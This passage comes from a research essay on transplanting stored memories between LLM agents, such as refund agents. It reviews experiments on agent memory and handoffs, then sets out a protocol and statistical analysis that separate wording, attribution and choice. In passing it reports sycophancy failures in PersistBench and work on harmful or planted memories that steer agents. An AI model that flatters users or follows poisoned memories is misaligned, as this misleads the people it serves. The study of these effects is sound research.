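A further test with the driving agent is better evidence. The researchers retrieved the same memories but replaced the stored responses with the correct paths, which immediately changed the agent's performance. The agent had therefore been using the stored responses, including their errors, so a flawed response of its own could mislead it on later tasks once saved. Its success rate was 40.5 percent when it kept only its original memories, 32.5 percent when it saved everything it did, and 50.9 percent when it saved only the responses that passed a strict check against the right answers.

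The original memories came from training data or, for the network agent, from GPT-4o, while the agents mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents therefore started with foreign memories and gradually added their own. Their own memories also tended to match new tasks more closely, because there were more of them. The study did not compare own and foreign memories at the same level of similarity, so it does not separate the effect of authorship from that of similarity. A planned path is also mostly coordinates, so it reveals little about its author.

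In a transplant, experience-following would make the result depend on the test cases. A refund agent with a donor's memories might copy the donor closely when a customer sends an altered receipt like one in those memories, but behave like a blank agent when the complaint is about a late delivery. Researchers should therefore test the donor and recipient on the same cases and record which memories each retrieves.

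### Adopting a history without treating it as one's own

Recipients in all these experiments adopted much of what they were given. A recipient would do this whether it took the history for its own or treated it as someone else's useful example. One way to distinguish these cases is to tell the recipient who wrote the history and see whether its behavior changes.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handovers between agents that fix software bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 started each task, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 took over partway through. Opus received Haiku's full record in the ordinary conversation format, with no notice of the change. On the tasks where a handover took place, Haiku alone fixed 60.7 percent of the bugs and Opus alone fixed 79.2 percent. Opus with Haiku's record fixed 69.2 percent, which is less than halfway from Haiku's rate to Opus's.

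The record itself caused part of the loss. When the researchers deleted it but kept Haiku's changes to the code, Opus fixed 72.4 percent. The same comparison with a pair of GPT-5.6 models gave a larger gain, from 67.5 to 79.7 percent. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, deleting the record made results worse, much as pruning and summarizing did in the shopping and travel tasks.

In a separate test with the full record, the researchers added a message telling Opus that the preceding work came from a previous agent using a different model. Its success rate rose only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent. The researchers ran each task once per condition, so a difference this small could be chance. Opus may have already noticed that the work wasn't its own, or it may have assumed it was and the correction made little difference. In either case, Haiku's record still lowered Opus's success rate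 after the message. The message might have changed how Opus judged particular decisions without affecting how many bugs it fixed.

Memories can also change an agent without describing its past. Dabas and colleagues gave models memories of a user's impatience or thrift, and these affected how the models did unrelated tasks. Some of the memories shared words with the task, such as "quick", so the researchers also tried memories written for other tasks, with no such overlap. The effect was then 85 percent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent in GPT-5.4. In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or thrifty.

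These models had no reason to think they were the impatient person in the notes, but they still made hasty choices. Similarly, a refund agent might grow stricter after reading a donor's forty refusals because they look like company policy or because it mistakes them for its own past, and we couldn't tell which from its refusal rate alone.

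## Transplant designs that separate wording, attribution and choice

A researcher can test why a recipient became stricter by comparing the refusal rates of several copies of it, each given memories that differ in only one respect. The difference can be in the wording, the author named in the context, or who made the recorded decisions. A single refusal rate can't distinguish between these causes. No published experiment appears to make all these comparisons, but researchers have already used most of the necessary techniques.

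### Causal tests of agent memory

The basic technique is to save an agent partway through a task, then run several copies from that point with different memories. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did this in four environments, at the first point where an agent lost its earlier context and had to rely on its saved files. One copy kept its files, another got blank ones, and a third got files of the same length from a different task. Everything else stayed the same. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points with blank files and by 11.5 with files from a different task.

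*PersistBench* (2026) used a similar swap to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user too readily. Models failed in 59 to 100 percent of cases with the original memories, but in only 6 to 42 percent with memories from other cases.

These swaps replaced the memory with one about the wrong thing, so they show that content matters. A test of authorship has to keep the content the same while changing the author.

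*ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed smaller parts of a memory. Its agents chose among data-collection methods based on a log of earlier methods and their scores. Swapping scores between methods changed the agents' choices, but reordering intact entries did not. However, some memory systems with limited space were sensitive to order, so a transplant experiment should keep entries in the same order throughout.

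In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) emptied, scrambled or replaced what agents had stored about earlier attempts. Agents usually did much worse after changes to full records, but often did about as well after changes to only the condensed lessons. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered success, but replacing them with meaningless symbols barely did. This result is more worrying for transplants because a recipient might also ignore the content of short notes, whoever wrote them, and every rewording would then look harmless.

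### The protocol

Suppose the donor is a cautious refund agent and the recipient a lenient one, and both run on the same model with frozen weights. The experiment could go as follows:

1. The researcher fixes the model, tools and decoding settings. Alisch and colleagues used an open-weight model on their own servers for this reason, since companies can update a commercial model without changing its name.
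2. The donor and recipient separately work through the same queue of claims. A script determines how each customer reacts to a refund or a refusal. The recipient then starts again from its original state and works through the queue a second time, which produces a parallel run.
3. The researcher keeps the pairs of agents that made the same decisions and saves their memories.
4. The researcher prepares the reworded memories and checks their content.
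5. Each memory goes into a fresh copy of the recipient, through the same export and import procedure.
6. Every copy decides the same set of new claims, several times over. The refusal rate on these claims is the main outcome.
7. The researcher restores further copies from the state saved just before step 6 and measures whether they recognize the memory as foreign.
8. The two agents exchange roles, and steps 4 to 7 are repeated.

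The shared queue removes the source of Church's bias, because one agent's temperament no longer determines which claims the other reads about. The matching in step 3 is harder, because two agents with different personas will rarely agree on forty difficult claims. The queue would need to consist mostly of clear cases, such as obviously altered receipts, but a decision that any agent would have made may have little effect on the agent that made it.

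### What each memory tests

| Memory given to the recipient | Explanation it tests | What may spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, with headings but no entries | Whether any history matters | The recipient may act like a new employee and be unusually careful |
| Its own, exported and re-imported unchanged | Whether copying alone changes behavior | Hidden tags or lost files |
| Its own from the parallel run | How much two histories by the same author differ in effect | The two runs may record different things |
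| The donor's, as written | The full transplant, with wording and content combined | A difference has several possible causes |
| The donor's events, reworded by the recipient | Whether familiar wording removes the difference | Lost reasons, or the recipient's own judgments slipped in |
| Both agents' memories, reworded by a third model | Whether a difference remains when both are equally foreign | A new foreign style, and loss of detail in both |

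The re-imported memory is the proper baseline. When Alisch and colleagues restarted the world with the added authoritarian agent, they exported and re-imported its final state for the control run as well as for the runs with exchanged histories, so the restart couldn't explain a difference between the runs.

With frozen weights, a recipient given the memory from its own parallel run is in the same state as the agent that wrote it, so there is no foreign author to notice. This comparison measures how much behavior varies because the same agent happened to record different things. If replacing the recipient's own memory with the donor's changes behavior by no more than that, there is no difference to attribute to authorship.

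The third model must reword both memories. If it reworded only one, the effects of authorship and rewriting would be impossible to separate. *New Model, Old Habits* proposes summarizing only the weaker model's sessions, which worked better than summarizing everything in 11 of 16 settings. That may be sensible in a product, but it would create this confound in an experiment.

For the same reason, another memory worth adding is the recipient's own notes, reworded by the recipient. It serves as a control, like a sham operation in surgery. If the recipient behaves differently with these notes than with its originals, rewriting has an effect even when the author stays the same.

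These memories separate wording from content, but testing the effect of choice requires a separate comparison. With frozen weights, the researcher can use the pair of edited records described earlier, which differ in whether the agent or a supervisor decided to refuse each claim.

If the recipient learns by updating its weights, the researcher needs two copies that start out identical. One copy makes the decisions, while the yoked copy receives the same claims with those decisions already made. Both train on the same record and read the same memory before the test. Any difference between them beyond sampling noise must come from how making the decisions, rather than reading them, changed the weights, although that effect may be due to the training method.

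### Labels and placement

Each memory except the blank one comes with the label "You wrote these notes," the label "Another agent wrote these notes," or no mention of an author. Each of these versions is tested separately in the agent's own earlier turn and in a document from the user. That makes 36 versions of the six memories in the table, and the blank one brings the total to 37. With 20 pairs of agents and 40 test claims, one pass in one direction takes 29,600 sessions. This is expensive but not unrealistic, since Alisch and colleagues ran 15,972 sessions for their transplants.

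Crossing the two factors creates some deliberate contradictions. Putting a donor's note in the recipient's turn but labeling it as another agent's tests whether a label can cancel the attribution that the turn implies. Putting the recipient's own note in a document and labeling it as the recipient's tests whether a label can create an attribution that the position doesn't imply. Kumaran et al. and Khullar et al. each tested only one of these labels, on different tasks and models. This design would test both on the same task and model.

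Labels can spoil the comparison if they change more than the stated author. "Another agent" may suggest a worse agent, so the label should add that the other agent runs on the same model. A warning about inserted text made Claude Opus 4.5 warier, and any mention of authorship may have a similar effect on a model. Comparing the labeled versions with the unlabeled ones shows how large this effect is.

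Varying where the notes appear creates a different problem, because notes look natural in a file but odd as a reply, and a recipient might react to the oddity. The researcher can reduce this effect by having the user ask the agent to read out its notes, and by including the same request before the file.

### Checking the reworded memories

A rewrite can change a memory in ways nobody asked for. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), a model rewrote an agent's memory overnight, and in one condition the researchers had replaced 40 percent of the material with passages from *Moby-Dick*. After nine nights, the memory contained none of the novel but had 112 notes marking content as corrupted, although the rewrite instructions never mentioned corruption. These counts come from a single run. Notes like these would tell the recipient of a transplanted memory that something was wrong with it.

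Small, plausible errors are worse than obvious damage. In the same study, the agent answered questions whose answers appeared in several places, at least one of them intact. It got 79 percent right when the other copies had turned into random text, but only 40 percent when they contained a believable wrong detail. So a reworded note that changes a refund from $80 to $18 could do more harm than one that omits the amount.

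Before rewording, the researcher should list the facts in each entry: the claim, the evidence, the decision, who made it, the reason and the outcome. Another model, which isn't told where the text came from, then extracts the same kinds of facts from the reworded version. Comparing the lists reveals missing reasons, altered numbers and additions. Emphasis needs a separate check, because a rewrite can preserve every fact and still double the space given to a topic such as fraud. The share of words about each topic is a crude but useful measure of emphasis.

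In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule when studying harmful memories. They rewrite one memory at a time to neutralize it, then continue the task from the same saved state with and without the rewrite. They keep a comparison only if the rewrite removed the suspected cause and preserved the harmless content.

If a rewording in a transplant experiment fails its check, the researcher can redo it. If it keeps failing, the researcher should drop that pair of agents from every comparison, not just the one with the faulty text. The researcher decides this before any agent takes the test, so the decision can't favor one memory over another. However, the results then apply only to histories that can be reworded well enough to pass the check.

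Length, headings, dates and the order of entries should also match across versions. The researcher should compare the raw text that reaches the model, because the hidden tags that misled Wang and colleagues didn't appear in their software's viewer.

### Measuring recognition on copies

Survey researchers have long had trouble deciding when to ask a question that might influence their results. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this dilemma. Asking before the treatment may change how people react to it, but if researchers ask afterwards, the treatment may influence the answers.

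With agents, researchers can avoid the first problem. One copy can decide the refund claims without being asked about authorship, while another copy, restored from the same saved state, answers that question. The decisions and the answers then can't affect each other. The answers still depend on which memory the second copy received, so the second problem remains.

#### Direct questions

The simplest measure of self-recognition is the "me" or "not me" question that Wang and colleagues used. The recipient's own re-imported memory gives the false alarm rate, which is how often the recipient answers "not me" to notes it wrote. If it answers "not me" to 60 percent of the donor's notes and 50 percent of its own, it can barely tell them apart. Because the wording of the question changes the answers so much, the researcher should use several versions and report them all.

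#### Entropy

For open-weight models, the researcher can also record the entropy of the model's predictions as it reads each memory, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did with chat replies. A plain comparison would be misleading if one agent's notes were harder to predict for any reader. Having both agents read both memories solves this. If $H_i(h_j)$ is the average entropy of agent *i* on notes by agent *j*, the extra uncertainty about foreign notes is

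$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,H_r(h_d) - H_r(h_r) + H_d(h_r) - H_d(h_d)\,\right]$$

For example, suppose the recipient's entropy is 0.9 nats on the donor's notes and 0.6 on its own, while the donor's is 0.7 on the recipient's notes and 0.8 on its own. The recipient's entropy is 0.3 nats higher on the other agent's notes than on its own, but the donor's is 0.1 lower, so the average difference is only 0.1. The two differ because the donor's notes are less predictable for both agents.

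Researchers can also use entropy to check whether a rewording worked. If the recipient's entropy is still well above what it is on its own notes when it reads the donor's reworded notes, the new wording isn't familiar enough to test the hypothesis.

#### Resistance

Resistance is harder to measure because a recipient that departs from the donor's strictness also scores lower on the main outcome, so using the same refusals to measure both would be circular. The researcher can instead plant a few trivial habits in the notes, such as preferring one harmless greeting to another, and see whether the recipient keeps them. Some habits should match the recipient's usual preferences and others should oppose them. If the recipient drops only the opposing habits, it probably disagrees with those habits and may not have noticed who wrote them.

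### The bias from dropping recipients that noticed

Using these measures to exclude every recipient that detected the transplant can create a difference where none exists. The exclusion appears to remove the confound because the remaining agents took the memories as their own.

Suppose neither authorship nor choice has any effect. Half the recipients are suspicious and refuse 60 percent of claims, and the other half are trusting and refuse 20 percent, whichever memory they have. Only the suspicious agents notice that they didn't write the donor's notes.

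| Recipients | Refusal rate with either memory | With own memory | With donor's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious half | 60% | Kept | Dropped |
| Trusting half | 20% | Kept | Kept |
| Average of all recipients | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average of those kept | | 40% | 20% |

The full groups are equal, but after the exclusions, agents with their own memory look twice as strict as agents with a donor's.

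Excluding the same number of agents from both groups doesn't solve the problem. If the trusting agents also disowned their own notes, perhaps because the refusals in them seemed harsh, the researcher would drop half of each group. The remaining agents would refuse 60 percent of claims with their own memory and 20 percent with the donor's, so the false difference would be even larger.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove that both errors can occur in any randomized experiment. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that dropped subjects for failing such a check. They also repeated a survey about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Two of its groups failed the check at similar rates, 6.4 and 7.5 percent, but different kinds of people failed in each.

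They first recommend comparing all subjects by assigned group, whether or not they passed the check. In a transplant, this comparison measures the effect of receiving a donor's memory, including any effect of noticing it. They also derive limits on the average score of subjects who would pass the check under every treatment. For each group, the researcher divides the other group's failure rate by this group's pass rate. Removing that share of the highest scores among the group's passing subjects gives the lower limit, and removing the same share of the lowest scores instead gives the upper limit.

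If 30 percent of recipients detect the donor's notes and 10 percent wrongly disown their own, the share is 0.10 / 0.70, or 14 percent, for the donor's memory and 0.30 / 0.90, or 33 percent, for their own. If half of each group fails, the share is 0.5 / 0.5, or 100 percent, so no scores remain and the limits are uninformative.

Agents allow a better solution than people do because they can be copied. A researcher can give each memory to a separate copy of the same agent, find the agents that accept both memories as their own, and compare those agents under the two conditions. A person receives only one treatment, so no one knows whether that person would also have passed the check under the other. In the table, the agents that accept both memories are the trusting agents, and the difference for them is correctly zero. Detection varies between runs, so each agent needs several checks. The result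 also applies only to agents that accept both memories, which may be few and unusual.

Even then, the checks are imperfect, and Nakamura and Imai (2026) show how to correct for this with three separate checks in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*. In one experiment they reanalyzed, people read tips on spotting false news and answered three questions about them. About 82 percent passed each question but only 66 percent passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66 percent had taken in the tips.

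Direct questions, entropy and resistance would supply three checks, but a transplant probably violates two of the method's assumptions. The first is that, given an agent's true state, an error on one check doesn't make an error on another more likely. Odd wording could violate this by both raising entropy and causing a false "not me." The second is that the treatment has no average effect on recipients that don't engage with it. But a recipient that knows the notes are foreign can still follow them closely, as Claude Opus 4.7 apparently did after being told that another model had produced its history.

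Varying attribution is safer than sorting agents by what they noticed. The researcher assigns the labels, so the agents that read "another agent wrote these notes" are the same, on average, as those that read "you wrote these notes."

Crashed sessions can cause the same bias if one memory makes crashes more likely. Alisch and colleagues lost 22 of their 15,972 sessions, too few to matter.

### Contrasts between memories

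The analysis consists of a few subtractions chosen in advance. The refusal rates in this table are invented and represent one average pair, with unlabeled notes in a document.

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Own memory minus donor's, both as written | 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 | The whole difference |
| Own memory minus parallel run's | 0.45 − 0.44 = 0.01 | Variation between histories by one author |
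| Donor's events reworded by the recipient, minus donor's as written | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | Familiar wording |
| Own memory minus donor's, both reworded by the third model | 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03 | What remains when the wording is equally foreign |

Wording explains most of the difference here, since familiar wording recovers three quarters of it and equally foreign wording nearly removes it. If the content of the notes were responsible instead, the third result would be near zero and the fourth near 0.20.

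Rewording by the third model also lowered the score for the recipient's own memory, from 0.45 to 0.30. The foreign style or a loss of detail could explain the drop. The notes that the recipient reworded itself can't distinguish these causes on their own, because the recipient may edit more carefully than the third model. A second outside model with a different style would help distinguish them, as would the content checks.

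Refusal rates can hide changes in individual decisions, since two agents may each refuse 40 percent of claims but refuse different ones. Xu and colleagues measure how often decisions differ between two conditions and subtract how often they differ between repeated runs of the same condition. If two memories lead to different decisions on 30 percent of claims, and repeated runs differ on 20 percent with one memory and 24 percent with the other, the corrected disagreement is

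$$30 - \tfrac{1}{2}(20 + 24) = 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

With this many conditions, some comparisons will look significant by chance. For one of their tests, Xu and colleagues named two main contrasts in advance and used stricter 97.5 percent intervals for them. In a transplant experiment, the two comparisons that involve rewording are the natural choices for main contrasts.

### Pairs as the unit, and how many

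Testing an agent's memory at many checkpoints produces many scores, but scores from the same pair of agents are not independent. Alisch and colleagues first compared memory and persona transplants in a single pair, whose ten checkpoints were similar enough to count as only about 6.7 independent ones. Even fully independent checkpoints would have described only that pair.

They then averaged the checkpoints within each of twenty pairs and analyzed the twenty averages. The memory transplant moved recipients further than the persona transplant by 0.037 on their distance scale. In the original pair, the difference measured the same way was −0.020, and more checkpoints from that pair would have made this estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

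The differences had a standard deviation of 0.067 across pairs. The smallest true difference that an experiment with *n* pairs has an 80 percent chance of detecting is approximately

$$\delta \approx (t_{0.975} + t_{0.80})\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = (2.09 + 0.86) \times \frac{0.067}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.044$$

where *s* is the standard deviation and the *t* values come from the *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The result matches the figure Alisch and colleagues report. It is about 11 percent of the distance that their transplants moved the recipients, so twenty pairs could reveal an effect of wording that accounted for a tenth of a transplant's influence, if that effect varied between pairs to the same degree. Halving the detectable difference takes about eighty pairs.

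Testing whether a label matters more for the donor's notes than for the recipient's own requires more pairs, because the researcher has to subtract one difference from another. If the two differences vary independently, the variance doubles, and so does the number of pairs needed.

An experiment on authorship should also use a different donor for each pair, because a single shared donor's writing might be unusually easy or hard to recognize.

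### Testing for equivalence

Some of the most useful results would be differences close to zero, for instance between a re-imported memory and the original. A nonsignificant result doesn't establish that a difference is close to zero, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that the researcher would consider unimportant. Two one-sided tests then check whether the difference is below the margin and above its negative. In practice, two conditions count as equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between these two limits.

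For the twenty pairs, the interval ran from 0.011 to 0.063. It excludes zero, so the memory transplant had a slightly larger effect than the persona transplant. It also lies within ±0.075 but not within ±0.05, so the two effects were equivalent only by the wider standard. For the single pair, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.32), but the interval ran from −0.027 to 0.067 and could not rule out a difference larger than the one later found in the twenty pairs.

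The equivalence margin should depend on the size of the effect under study. If choice could plausibly change the score by 0.05, showing that copying changes it by less than 0.075 is not enough. With the same variation between pairs and a true difference of zero, about 17 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within ±0.05. A margin of ±0.025 would require more than 60 pairs for the same chance.

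Scores can also be equivalent because recipients ignore the content of their notes, as agents often did with condensed lessons in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The donor's memory, the recipient's own and every reworded version will then produce the same score. A researcher who finds equivalence should therefore also test a memory of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a warehouse's stock. There is reason to think that recipients used the other memories only if this one produces a different refusal rate.
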